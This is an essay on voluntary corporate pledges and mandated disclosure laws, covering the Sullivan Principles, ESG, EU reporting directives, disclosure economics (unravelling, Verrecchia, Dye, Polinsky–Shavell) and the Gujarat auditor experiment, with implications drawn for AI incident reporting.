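# Voluntary corporate commitments and mandated disclosure: the record in human rights, CSR and ESG, and what it implies for reporting AI incidents

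## Voluntary commitments and disclosure laws: definitions and a short history

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law requires it to make or keep. Since the 1970s, companies have made such promises about the treatment of workers, pollution, the conduct of guards at mines and oilfields and, more recently, the safety of AI systems. Governments have sometimes left these promises to stand alone and sometimes backed or replaced them with mandated disclosure, a legal duty to give specified information to the public or an authority. For example, a disclosure law might require a factory to publish its emissions without limiting them. Legislators now face a similar choice about AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it.

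### Terms

A clothing company that says no child will work in its suppliers' factories has made a promise about conduct. If it says it will publish a list of those factories every year, it has made a promise to disclose. If a statute requires it to publish the list, it has a legal duty to disclose. A company can meet one of these obligations and fail another. For example, if it also promised to report on child labour every year and honestly reported a rise, it would keep that promise to disclose but break its promise about conduct.

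Self-regulation is the broader practice of companies or their associations writing rules for themselves, with or without outside checks. BSR's *Aligning Transparency and Disclosure Practices with Human Rights Responsibilities* (2025) defines a disclosure as information that a company reveals about itself and that others could not otherwise get or easily find. Much voluntary reporting barely meets that definition. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019) cites figures from an American standard-setting body showing that 83 per cent of companies registered with the US securities regulator put some sustainability information in their filings, but that about half of registered companies offer fairly generic or boilerplate text.

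Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a company does for society or the environment beyond its legal duties. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the three non-financial categories on which investors assess companies. Christensen and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably, as many people do. The difference matters because investors can lose interest in ESG before any company has changed its conduct, and companies then have one less reason to continue their CSR work.

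The field of business and human rights starts with the people a company may harm. A company cannot choose which of its workers' rights to respect the way it chooses which CSR causes to support, such as schools or clinics. The field's central tool is human rights due diligence, the process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for harm to people in its operations and supply chain.

### Promises, from Sullivan to ESG

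| Year | Measure | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Sullivan Principles for US companies in South Africa | Promise about conduct |
| 1986 | US Toxics Release Inventory | Legal duty to disclose |
| 2000 | UN Global Compact | Promise about conduct |
| 2000 | Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights | Promise about conduct |
| 2003–04 | UN draft Norms | Proposed legal duties of conduct, never in force |
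| 2004 | ESG enters investors' vocabulary | Method of assessing companies |
| 2010 | Disclosure sections of the US Dodd-Frank Act | Legal duty to disclose |
| 2011 | UN Guiding Principles | Non-binding standard for conduct and disclosure |
| 2014 | First EU reporting directive | Legal duty to disclose |
| 2015 | UK Modern Slavery Act | Legal duty to disclose |
| 2022 | Second EU reporting directive | Legal duty to disclose |
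| 2024 | EU due diligence directive | Legal duty about conduct |

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister in Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors in 1971 and at first wanted the company to leave South Africa. By 1977 he had settled for a code of conduct. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles* lists Ford, IBM, Mobil and Union Carbide among the first twelve signers. The signers promised to desegregate canteens and workplaces, pay equally for equal work and train black staff for better jobs, all within the limits of South African law.

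Few companies signed Sullivan's code out of conviction alone. *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman, 2003) traces the code's spread to American students, who after the Soweto uprising of 1976 pressed their universities to sell shares in companies with South African business. Harvard and others replied that they would keep shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform, and Sullivan's code was the only standard available for judging this. The number of signers rose to 146 in 1982, according to *Stampeding toward the Exit* (Sethi and Williams, 2000).

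The signers were more willing to promise good conduct than to promise disclosure. Union Carbide wrote to Sullivan in April 1977 that it had taken down nearly all its "whites-only" signs, and that the best way to keep them down was "to be quiet about it". Managers from the signing companies designed the reporting forms and planned to publish only a composite report. Investors needed to compare companies, so the consulting firm Arthur D. Little began to publish a grade for each. It relied almost entirely on what the companies told it. Community spending was the only item it judged entirely on verified data, and managers soon learned that spending raised the grade. They paid for classrooms and ambulances, but as far as Seidman could establish, nobody monitored whether workers could join a union.

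In 1985 Sullivan gave the South African government two years to end apartheid. It did not, and in June 1987 he called on the nearly 200 American companies still in the country to leave within nine months. He called the principles a catalyst for change and denied that he was backing away from them, but he had concluded that they could not end apartheid. The signers' council of 104 chief executives regretted his call. Its co-chairman, Allan Murray of Mobil, told reporters that "we will now have to carry out the Sullivan Principles without Sullivan" (*Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*, Los Angeles Times).

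Many companies were already leaving South Africa. The country was in recession and in revolt, Congress had imposed sanctions, and head offices had begun to decide that the business was not worth the trouble. More than 100 American companies had sold their South African subsidiaries in the eighteen months before Sullivan spoke, and by 1993 only 50 signers remained. Leaving did not necessarily break a company's promise, because the code applied only while the company did business in South Africa, and the anti-apartheid movement had always wanted companies to leave. But the buyer of a subsidiary did not inherit the seller's commitment. Reid Weedon, who ran the grading at Arthur D. Little, told of a local manager who had just raised his company from the bottom grade to the top when its American parent sold it. The new owners told him to stop running the place as a charity.

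The case raises the question of whether a commitment lasts when its cost rises or its reward falls, and whether a legal duty to disclose is any more likely to last. The same question applies to everything that followed.

In 2000, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan launched the Global Compact, a short list of principles on human rights, labour and the environment that companies are asked to adopt. The UN later added corruption to the list. The Compact had over 1,700 participants by early 2005 but no monitoring mechanism, according to a report by the UN human rights office, United Nations (2005). Also in 2000, oil and mining companies agreed the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights with the American and British governments and several campaigning groups. These principles cover the guards and soldiers who protect the companies' sites.

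Meanwhile, a UN expert body drafted much stricter rules. Its Norms of August 2003 would have placed human rights duties on companies directly under international law. Governments gave the draft little support. In April 2004, the UN Commission on Human Rights thanked the experts for "useful elements and ideas" but declared that the text, which it had not requested, had "no legal standing" (United Nations, 2004).

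The human rights office then collected the arguments. Employers' groups and many states argued that only states have duties under human rights law, that nobody had shown a need to abandon the voluntary approach, and that binding rules might shift effort from voluntary schemes to meeting the bare minimum. Supporters of binding rules, including most non-governmental organisations, answered that voluntary schemes work for well-intentioned companies but leave many others out and guarantee victims no remedy. Neither side had much evidence on whether voluntary schemes were working, which, unlike the point about international law, was a question of fact.

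In 2005 the Commission asked for a special representative to start again, and the political scientist John Ruggie took the post. He found many initiatives but none large enough to move markets. *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie 2011) put the number of transnational companies at 80,000. Even if every participant in the Compact in 2005 had been a transnational company, the Compact would have covered only about 2 per cent of them. Ruggie's principles rest on a state duty to protect people from abuse by companies, a corporate responsibility to respect human rights, and access to remedy for victims. They create no new obligations in international law, but Ruggie advised states to use a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures, and to require companies to report on their human rights impacts where appropriate. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in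 June 2011.

In 2004 the Global Compact and a group of banks and asset managers published *Who Cares Wins*, which popularised the term ESG and argued that companies would be worth more to their shareholders if they handled environmental, social and governance issues well. By 2020 fund managers had labelled $17.1 trillion as sustainable investments, a third of all assets under management in the United States, according to an industry count that Christensen and colleagues cite. A good ESG record could therefore help a company raise capital more cheaply, as long as investors cared about it.

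### Laws, from toxic releases to the EU directives

Mandatory disclosure also has a link to Union Carbide. In December 1984, gas from its Indian subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, and in 1986 Congress passed a law on chemical hazards that created the Toxics Release Inventory. Industrial plants above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures for each plant. The law set no new limits on releases.

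That year Congress also passed the *Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986* over President Reagan's veto. The Act wrote into law a code of conduct for American employers in South Africa, the subject of Sullivan's principles. When Congress repealed the Act's other provisions (U.S. Congress, 1993), it set separate terms for ending the code.

Later laws extended disclosure requirements to supply chains. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a financial regulation law, required listed companies to report whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups funded themselves from the mines. The UK Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires businesses with a turnover of £36 million or more to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. A business can comply by stating that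 it has done nothing.

The European Union went furthest. Its first reporting directive, adopted in 2014, covered large companies with more than 500 employees and took effect in 2017. The second, adopted in 2022, added detailed standards and required companies to have outsiders check their reports. It made compulsory much of what BSR describes as decades of voluntary practice. The 2024 due diligence directive differs in requiring large companies to prevent and remedy harm as well as report on it. The EU has since narrowed both the reporting rules and the due diligence directive.

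These laws have different purposes. Christensen and colleagues distinguish a narrow approach, which gives investors the information that bears on a company's finances, from a broad one, which is meant to change what companies do through publicity. The EU combines the two under the name "double materiality", asking companies to report both how social and environmental matters affect them and how they affect society and the environment. A narrow law can succeed without preventing any harm. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the broad approach is popular partly because a duty to report looks less intrusive than a duty to act, and they warn that the broad approach can still have unintended effects.

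### Why comparing signers with non-signers misleads

Suppose some chemical plants sign a pledge to cut a pollutant and others do not. The invented figures below give average emissions per plant, in tonnes per year.

| | Before the pledge | After the pledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 60 | 48 | −12 |
| Non-signers | 100 | 90 | −10 |

Signers emit 42 tonnes less than non-signers after the pledge, but they already emitted 40 tonnes less before it. Someone who compares only the later years may credit the pledge with all 42 tonnes. The earlier 40-tonne difference is a selection effect, a difference between the groups that signing did not cause. Selection can also make a useful pledge look harmful, when companies with bad records sign to deflect criticism.

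Comparing the signers before and after the pledge still overstates its effect. They cut 12 tonnes, but plants that promised nothing cut 10 tonnes over the same years, perhaps because fuel or equipment became cheaper. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, which leaves 2 tonnes. This method assumes that the signers would also have cut 10 tonnes without the pledge. If they had already ordered cleaner equipment and signed because they knew the cuts were coming, the pledge did not cause even those 2 tonnes. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups moved in parallel for some years before the pledge. Parallel trends make the assumption more believable but don't prove it.

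Seidman reports that among the Sullivan signers, the share of supervisors whom South African law classed as black, coloured or Asian rose from 3 per cent in 1977 to 16 per cent in 1993. There is no matching figure for companies that never signed, and the signers of 1993 were the few that had stayed. Union activists of the 1980s did compare signers with other multinationals and saw no difference in how they treated unions, though the activists had a side in the dispute.

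Disclosure laws are somewhat easier to study than voluntary commitments, because the legislature decides which companies they cover and a researcher can compare companies just above a size limit with those just below it. Studies of either must also continue past the point at which compliance becomes expensive. A study of the Sullivan Principles that ended in 1982, for example, would have covered only years in which the code was gaining signers.

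## What economic theory predicts about promises and silence

Economists judge how expensive a promise can become before a company breaks it by asking what the company would lose if people stopped trusting it. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) applies this reasoning to product quality. Sellers in its model expect to charge more in future than their goods cost to make, and they keep quality up to protect those profits. A promise about child labour or pollution can work in the same way.

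### When a promise is worth keeping

Suppose a clothing company has promised to keep child labour out of its suppliers' factories. Keeping the promise costs it c a year, in inspections and more expensive suppliers. The public's trust, while it lasts, is worth b a year to the company, through higher sales, cheaper capital or a friendlier regulator. If the company breaks the promise, outsiders find out in any given year with probability p, and then nobody trusts it again. The company values a dollar next year at d dollars today, where d is less than 1.

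A company that always keeps the promise earns b − c every year, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − d) today. A company that always breaks it earns the full b this year, but still has its reputation next year only with probability 1 − p. If V is the value of breaking the promise, then V = b + d(1 − p)V, which gives V = b/(1 − d(1 − p)). Keeping the promise is at least as profitable as breaking it only if

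c ≤ b × dp / (1 − d(1 − p)).

A company tempted to cheat for just one year faces the same limit.

Let d be 0.9 and b be 10, and suppose a promise costs the company 6 a year to keep. Keeping it is worth 40 to the company. Breaking it is worth about 18 if outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing each year, and about 53 if they have a 10% chance. The company therefore keeps its promise in the first case and breaks it in the second, though only the chance of being noticed has changed.

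| Value of trust (b) | Chance of detection (p) | Highest cost at which the company keeps its promise | Promise costing 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 8.2 | Kept |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.7 | Broken |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.1 | Broken |
| 5 | 1 | 4.5 | Broken |

Disclosure mainly affects p. The formula is consistent with the Sullivan signers' willingness to fund community projects, the only item the graders fully verified, though managers may also have chosen to fund classrooms because they expected them to cost less than unions.

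Competition and politics can change c and b. If a rival cuts its prices by using cheaper suppliers, c rises. If investors lose interest in ESG or a boycott ends, b falls. In the last row of the table, trust is worth only 5, so the company breaks a promise costing 6 even if outsiders are certain to notice. A disclosure law can therefore get a company to keep a promise it would otherwise break unnoticed, but only if the trust is worth more than keeping the promise costs.

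The limit also depends on how much the company cares about the future. If d falls to 0.5 in the first row, the limit drops from 8.2 to 3.3. A company about to sell a subsidiary is in roughly this position, because the buyer will bear most of the loss of trust.

The model favors promises by assuming that the public never forgives a broken one. If trust returned after one year, the limit in the first row would be only about 3.1. The model also takes b as given. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, noted that economists had not fully settled what happens to the profits in Klein and Leffler's model when new sellers can enter freely. On the other hand, the model leaves out managers who would keep a promise because they think it is right.

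### Joint promises and free riders

Companies often make promises jointly, as Sullivan's signers did. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) compares voluntary environmental programmes to clubs. Like a private golf course, a programme's good name is reserved for members, and many can use it at once. The main requirement for members is to meet the programme's standards, which gives the public cleaner air or water. A joint promise can also be more believable than a company's own, because a single member cannot easily rewrite the rules.

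A club's founders must choose between strict standards and a long list of members. Strict standards give the club a better reputation but cost more to meet, so fewer companies join. A larger club is better known, but if every company belongs, membership no longer shows which companies are good. Some clubs offer grades of membership, as the American green-building scheme LEED does with its silver, gold and platinum ratings. Generous rewards do not always attract more members. Nash found that government-run voluntary programmes offering the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members, and traced this to how the programmes were designed.

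Companies in the same industry share a reputation, so a company can free ride by staying out of a voluntary programme and benefiting when others improve their conduct. Some trade associations therefore require their members to take part in the programme. But companies can also free ride by joining and then ignoring the standards.

Suppose complying with a club's rules costs each member 6 a year, and the club's badge is worth 10 a year to each member as long as the public believes that all members comply. If nobody checks, each member can save 6 by doing nothing, and one more cheat hardly changes the badge's value. Once half the members have stopped complying and the public has noticed, the badge might be worth only 5. Honest members are then paying 6 for something worth 5, so they leave or stop complying, while members that do nothing stay because they still get 5 for free. This is adverse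 selection, in which the club's terms attract the companies it least wants. Researchers have often cited Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, as an example of such a weak club.

Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, publication of members' results and penalties as ways to stop cheating. All three cost money, and they help only if members are cheating on purpose. A small supplier that joined because a big customer insisted may not know how to meet the standard, and then training would do more good than a penalty. Sociologists put more weight on professional norms, which might keep members honest without inspections, but Potoski and Prakash treat that as an empirical question.

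The club's organisers can also cheat. They can quietly relax its standards after it has earned a good reputation, and the reputation may last for some time afterwards. Companies fear instead that the organisers will tighten the rules once members have spent money on joining. Some organisers address both concerns by making the rules hard to change. The International Organization for Standardization, which runs the most widely adopted environmental programme, requires three-quarters of its voting members to approve a new or changed standard.

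Companies in trouble also favour weak promises when they act alone. Crippa and Kalatzi Pantera (2024), in *Greening Criminal Records*, used difference-in-differences to study 771 American companies between 2010 and 2019. After a financial scandal, companies adopted 24 per cent more voluntary targets for cutting greenhouse gases. The increase came from the less ambitious kind, intensity targets, which limit emissions relative to the size of the business and so allow total emissions to grow. Crippa and Kalatzi Pantera argue that a disgraced company wants a promise that looks good and that it is unlikely to miss. They chose financial scandals because a company might respond to an environmental scandal by setting targets to head off an environmental law. All the companies in the sample took part in a voluntary emissions-reporting scheme, so the result may not hold for companies that report nothing.

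### Promises that keep a law away

An industry can gain a great deal by heading off, or forestalling, a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that a law's supporters must spend time and money to get it passed. If companies clean up enough on their own, the remaining gain from a law may be too small to justify a campaign.

For example, suppose a law would cut pollution by an amount worth 10 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost the public 4, leaving a net gain of 6. Now suppose the companies volunteer a cut worth 7. The law would add only 3, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so nobody campaigns, and the public gains 7 instead of 6. If the law would have cost the companies 8 and their own programme costs 5, they are better off too. An earlier version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* set out conditions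 under which forestalling a law benefits everyone, once the costs of influencing policy are included.

This good result depends on the companies doing what they promised. If they volunteer 7 but deliver only 2 after the campaign has ended, the public is 4 worse off than under the law. A new campaign would then be worth its cost, but the public would have to find out first. So forestalling is more dangerous where p is low, and a requirement to publish results would make it safer.

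Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut their toxic releases when the threat of regulation rose. But they measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, and people in places with more members may put pressure on companies in other ways.

A voluntary programme can also be a sign that attempts to legislate have already failed. In Lyon (2000), *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, governments may turn to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has ruled out an environmental tax. In that case the programme does not displace a law, but it may not achieve much either.

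Potoski and Prakash accept that some programmes exist to forestall laws, citing the voluntary programmes on global warming that President George W. Bush's administration set up in place of mandatory rules. But campaigning groups that are often hostile to companies have also founded programmes, for instance in forestry and fishing, and a wish to forestall laws does not explain these. Potoski and Prakash also think a programme's effects matter more than its founders' motives, since one that began as a way to avoid regulation can become serious later. Researchers have used survey experiments to test whether voluntary promises weaken public support for a law.

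### Why silence can amount to a confession

Companies hold much of the information that outsiders need to detect a broken promise. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, publishing good news and hiding bad news does not work, even when no law forbids it.

Suppose three companies had 0, 4 and 8 incidents last year, and buyers know the three figures but not which company had which. If all three stay silent, buyers assume the average, 4, for each. The company with 0 does better by publishing its figure. Once it does, buyers know that the two silent companies had 4 and 8, and assume an average of 6 for each. The company with 4 therefore publishes as well. This process, called unravelling, leaves only the company with 8 silent, and buyers can infer its figure without a report.

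Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples who cannot lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers can infer that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Grossman showed that this reasoning holds even for a monopolist who makes no repeat sales. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman facing a buyer, and suggested that such models could also describe a regulated company facing its regulator. Milgrom calls the listener's best policy "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything left out is very unfavourable.

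If unravelling always worked, a law against lying would be enough and mandated disclosure would add little. Christensen and colleagues argue that the benefits of disclosure do not by themselves justify a mandate, since companies that gain from disclosing will do it anyway. A mandate needs a further reason. One is that the public may learn about other companies from one company's report, a benefit the reporting company has no reason to consider. This applies strongly to incidents, because a fault in one company's product may also be present in its competitors'. Another is that a mandate can bind a company to report future bad news when its own promise to do so would not be believable.

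Unravelling also requires facts that outsiders can check. Anyone can count apples, but Grossman notes that a patient cannot verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Incidents can be counted only if companies agree on what to count. A company that reports no incidents under its own definition has told buyers little more than the doctor has told patients. Buyers must also be suspicious enough of silence, a condition that researchers have tested in the laboratory.

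### Why companies stay silent anyway

Even with a fixed definition and suspicious buyers, unravelling stops if disclosure does a company enough harm, as the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. In the example of the three companies, suppose that publishing a figure does as much damage as three extra incidents would. The company with no incidents still publishes. For the company with 4, publishing would now be as damaging as having 7 incidents, but buyers assume only 6 if it stays silent, so it stays silent. The company with 8 then benefits, because buyers cannot tell it apart from the company with 4 and assume it had 6 incidents rather than 8.

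Christensen and colleagues describe several such costs. A company has to prepare its report and perhaps pay someone to check it, and competitors, suppliers and unions can use what it publishes for investors. The effect on lawsuits is less clear, because overoptimistic forecasts can lead to them but admitting bad news can make them less likely or less expensive. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought AI companies might suppress what they know about risks unless they had some protection from liability. The participants suggested safe harbours, rules that protect those who report an incident from some penalties or legal claims. By Verrecchia's reasoning, a safe harbour should lead more companies to report because it lowers the cost of disclosure, but the workshop gathered opinions and did not test this.

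Managers also withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it would not change what the company earns. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that they can do this because outsiders often do not know whether managers have the information, and so cannot tell a company hiding bad news from one with no news.

Suppose there are twelve companies. Six have not looked for incidents, and companies like them have 4 on average. The other six have looked: two found none, two found 4 and two found 8. If all twelve are silent, buyers assume 4 for each. The two with no incidents publish, which raises the average among the silent to 4.8. The two with 4 incidents then publish as well. The process stops there, with the six that have not looked and the two with 8 incidents still silent, and their average is (6 × 4 + 2 × 8)/8 = 5. Buyers therefore assume 3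 fewer incidents than the true number for each company with 8, because they cannot distinguish it from the companies that never looked. They assume 1 more than the average of 4 for each company that never looked, because they suspect it of hiding something.

Companies gain less from silence if buyers know that most companies look for incidents. If only a tenth of companies had not looked, buyers would assume a silent company had 7 incidents instead of 5. Dye later found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to learn whether a company has received information.

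The two obstacles can call for different remedies. A safe harbour, for example, does little about outsiders' doubt over whether a company has looked. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) presents a stock market model in which easier trading in a company's shares makes disclosure more likely when the obstacle is cost, but can make it less likely when the obstacle is doubt about whether the manager knows anything.

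Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, fit Dye's case especially well. They leave no victim to complain, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company noticed anything. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, argues that no voluntary reporting scheme is likely to persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations, so some mandated disclosure will probably be necessary. The paper also notes evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits, so insurers may not make disclosure more likely.

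### A duty to report without a duty to look

A law that requires companies to report what they know also changes how much they want to find out. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compared mandatory and voluntary disclosure for companies that can choose whether to investigate their products. The twelve companies illustrate the main effect. The table gives the number of incidents that buyers assume, so a lower figure is better for the company.

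| | Finds 0 | Finds 4 | Finds 8 | Average if it looks | If it does not look | Gain from looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Duty to report | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Under voluntary disclosure, a company that looks for incidents can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so it will look if looking costs less than 2. Under a duty to report, it must publish the bad result too, and buyers can infer that a silent company has not looked, so they no longer suspect it of hiding anything. Looking then gains the company nothing on average. A company that already fears it had 8 incidents does best not to look, because buyers will assume that a silent company had only 4.

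The example is slightly exaggerated. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, a company with a duty to report still gains something from investigating its risk, because it can then set a better price, but it always gains less than it would under voluntary disclosure. They also note that if companies already have some idea of their risks, buyers will think worse of one that chooses not to investigate.

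Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers the bad news that companies already have, while voluntary disclosure leads more companies to investigate their products and so brings out more good news. That extra good news is a weak argument against mandatory incident reporting, because the purpose of reporting is to learn about failures, and companies would still hide the worst ones under a voluntary system. However, in the model a company cannot fix a fault it discovers. If companies usually repair what they find, a law that discourages them from investigating could do more damage than the model implies.

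Other economists have worried that people will gather too much information. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information before a sale, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Schweizer (2017), in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, also found that when the party gathering information has all the bargaining power, it overinvests in many situations. Shavell distinguishes information that can make something more valuable from mere foreknowledge. Information about incidents is usually the first kind, because it can help people prevent further incidents.

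*The enforcement of mandatory disclosure rules* (2018) models companies that may be caught and fined if they conceal what they found. In the model, stricter enforcement makes companies less likely to report selectively, but also less likely to investigate.

Liability for harm could help. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary and mandatory disclosure then have the same effect, because buyers expect full compensation and do not need to know the risk. If buyers can also take precautions, the company has a reason to publish bad news, because careful buyers reduce the compensation it owes. Both results depend on the company paying for all the harm, which is unlikely when victims cannot tell what hurt them or when the damage exceeds what the company owns.

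The more direct remedy is to require companies to investigate their products as well as report what they find. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would do no harm if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate. In practice, regulators have to specify the tests, and they know less about the product than its maker does. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not to test them with a heavier rider or to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes to see whether it resists fire. They do not have to test whether the smoke is toxic, so a maker that has not done so has no finding to disclose.

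## Laboratory and field experiments

Researchers cannot randomly assign a large oil company to sign a pledge and then watch it for ten years, so they have randomised smaller parts of the problem, such as who pays a factory's auditor. Random assignment deals with the selection effect, because chance decides which group each factory or person joins. The main drawback is that even the field experiments lasted two years at most, which is too short to show whether a company keeps a promise through a recession or a change of government.

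### How people read silence

Unravelling depends on people treating silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether they do. In their laboratory game, a sender knows a number and can reveal or hide it, and a receiver then guesses it. The sender cannot lie and does better when the guess is higher. Senders revealed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones, whereas unravelling predicts that they would reveal every number except the lowest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of hidden numbers, at least until they had received repeated feedback.

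Jin and colleagues asked the senders how they thought receivers would respond, and their answers were accurate on average. How much a sender hid was closely related to what that sender expected receivers to guess.

Trusting buyers can make a large difference in the example of the three companies with 0, 4 and 8 incidents. Suppose half the buyers read nothing into silence and assume that any silent company had 4 incidents, the average of the three. The company with 8 is still the only one to stay silent, but buyers now assume it had 6 on average instead of 8. Trusting buyers also make it more likely that a small drawback to publishing will keep a company silent. Suppose publishing does as much damage as 1.5 extra incidents, so that the company with 4 would be judged as if it had 5.5. If all buyers are suspicious, it publishes, because they would assume 6 if it stayed silent. If half are trusting,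 buyers would assume only 5 on average, so it stays silent.

The game had neither of the obstacles that Verrecchia and Dye described, since revealing the number cost nothing and the receiver knew that the sender had it. Senders still hid bad news, so companies might not publish the incidents they find even if a law made disclosure cheap and forced them to look. How well this result applies to real markets depends on the audience. Customers rarely learn what a silent company was hiding, so they get little feedback that might teach them to distrust silence. Professional investors who follow the same companies for years probably get more.

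### Pledges and support for laws

The theory of forestalling assumes that people become less keen on a law once companies have volunteered to do part of what it would require. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. The Audubon Society, an American conservation group, helped them reach the activists. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, including activists and officials, who might be expected to be harder to persuade than voters because they follow such matters as part of their work.

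The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This makes forestalling harder, because a few companies that stay out can undermine it. Potoski and Prakash observed that strict standards put companies off joining, so an industry that needs all its members to sign has a reason to set standards that the worst of them can accept.

The model of Maxwell and colleagues shows that losing interest in a law can be sensible, but people may also be too easily reassured. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), which deals with corporate practices such as selling cage-free eggs, considers whether support for a law falls because the public thinks companies are already managing the problem adequately. An experiment on attitudes cannot show whether companies are doing so. It also cannot show how long the effect lasts, and an official who sees no need for a law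 today may change her mind after the next accident.

### Who pays the auditor

Outside audits are a common remedy for broken promises, but the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the customer by reporting bad news. This arrangement is used for audits of financial accounts and for audits under ISO 14001, the environmental standard of the International Organization for Standardization.

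Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the regulator. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, which suggests that auditors were skipping many of the measurements.

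The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate. The remaining plants hired their own auditors as before, and the college staff checked a sample of those plants too towards the end of the experiment.

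Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke. When the engineers took their own readings, 59 per cent were over the limit. Most of the auditors' figures were just below it, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion. The table gives the share of particulate readings that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

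| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Auditor assigned and paid centrally | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the readings by plant-hired auditors falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, or roughly four-fifths, though some clustering of particulate readings below the limit remained.

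In Gujarat a change in incentives was enough to make the same audit firms much more truthful, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. Some firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant assigned to them than at a plant that had hired them. Bazerman and colleagues, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, had suggested instead that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

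About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant). For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, that is a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. Those plants averaged 191 milligrams per litre and the legal limit was 30, so a typical one could achieve the whole reduction and still be far over the limit. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and its size depends partly on a few extremely high readings in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the extremes, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

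Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants that filed audits had their water or electricity cut off at least once. A company that breaks a voluntary pledge faces no such penalty, so an honest audit might change its conduct less. The regulator also approved the changes and took part in the study team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, one of the experiment's funders.

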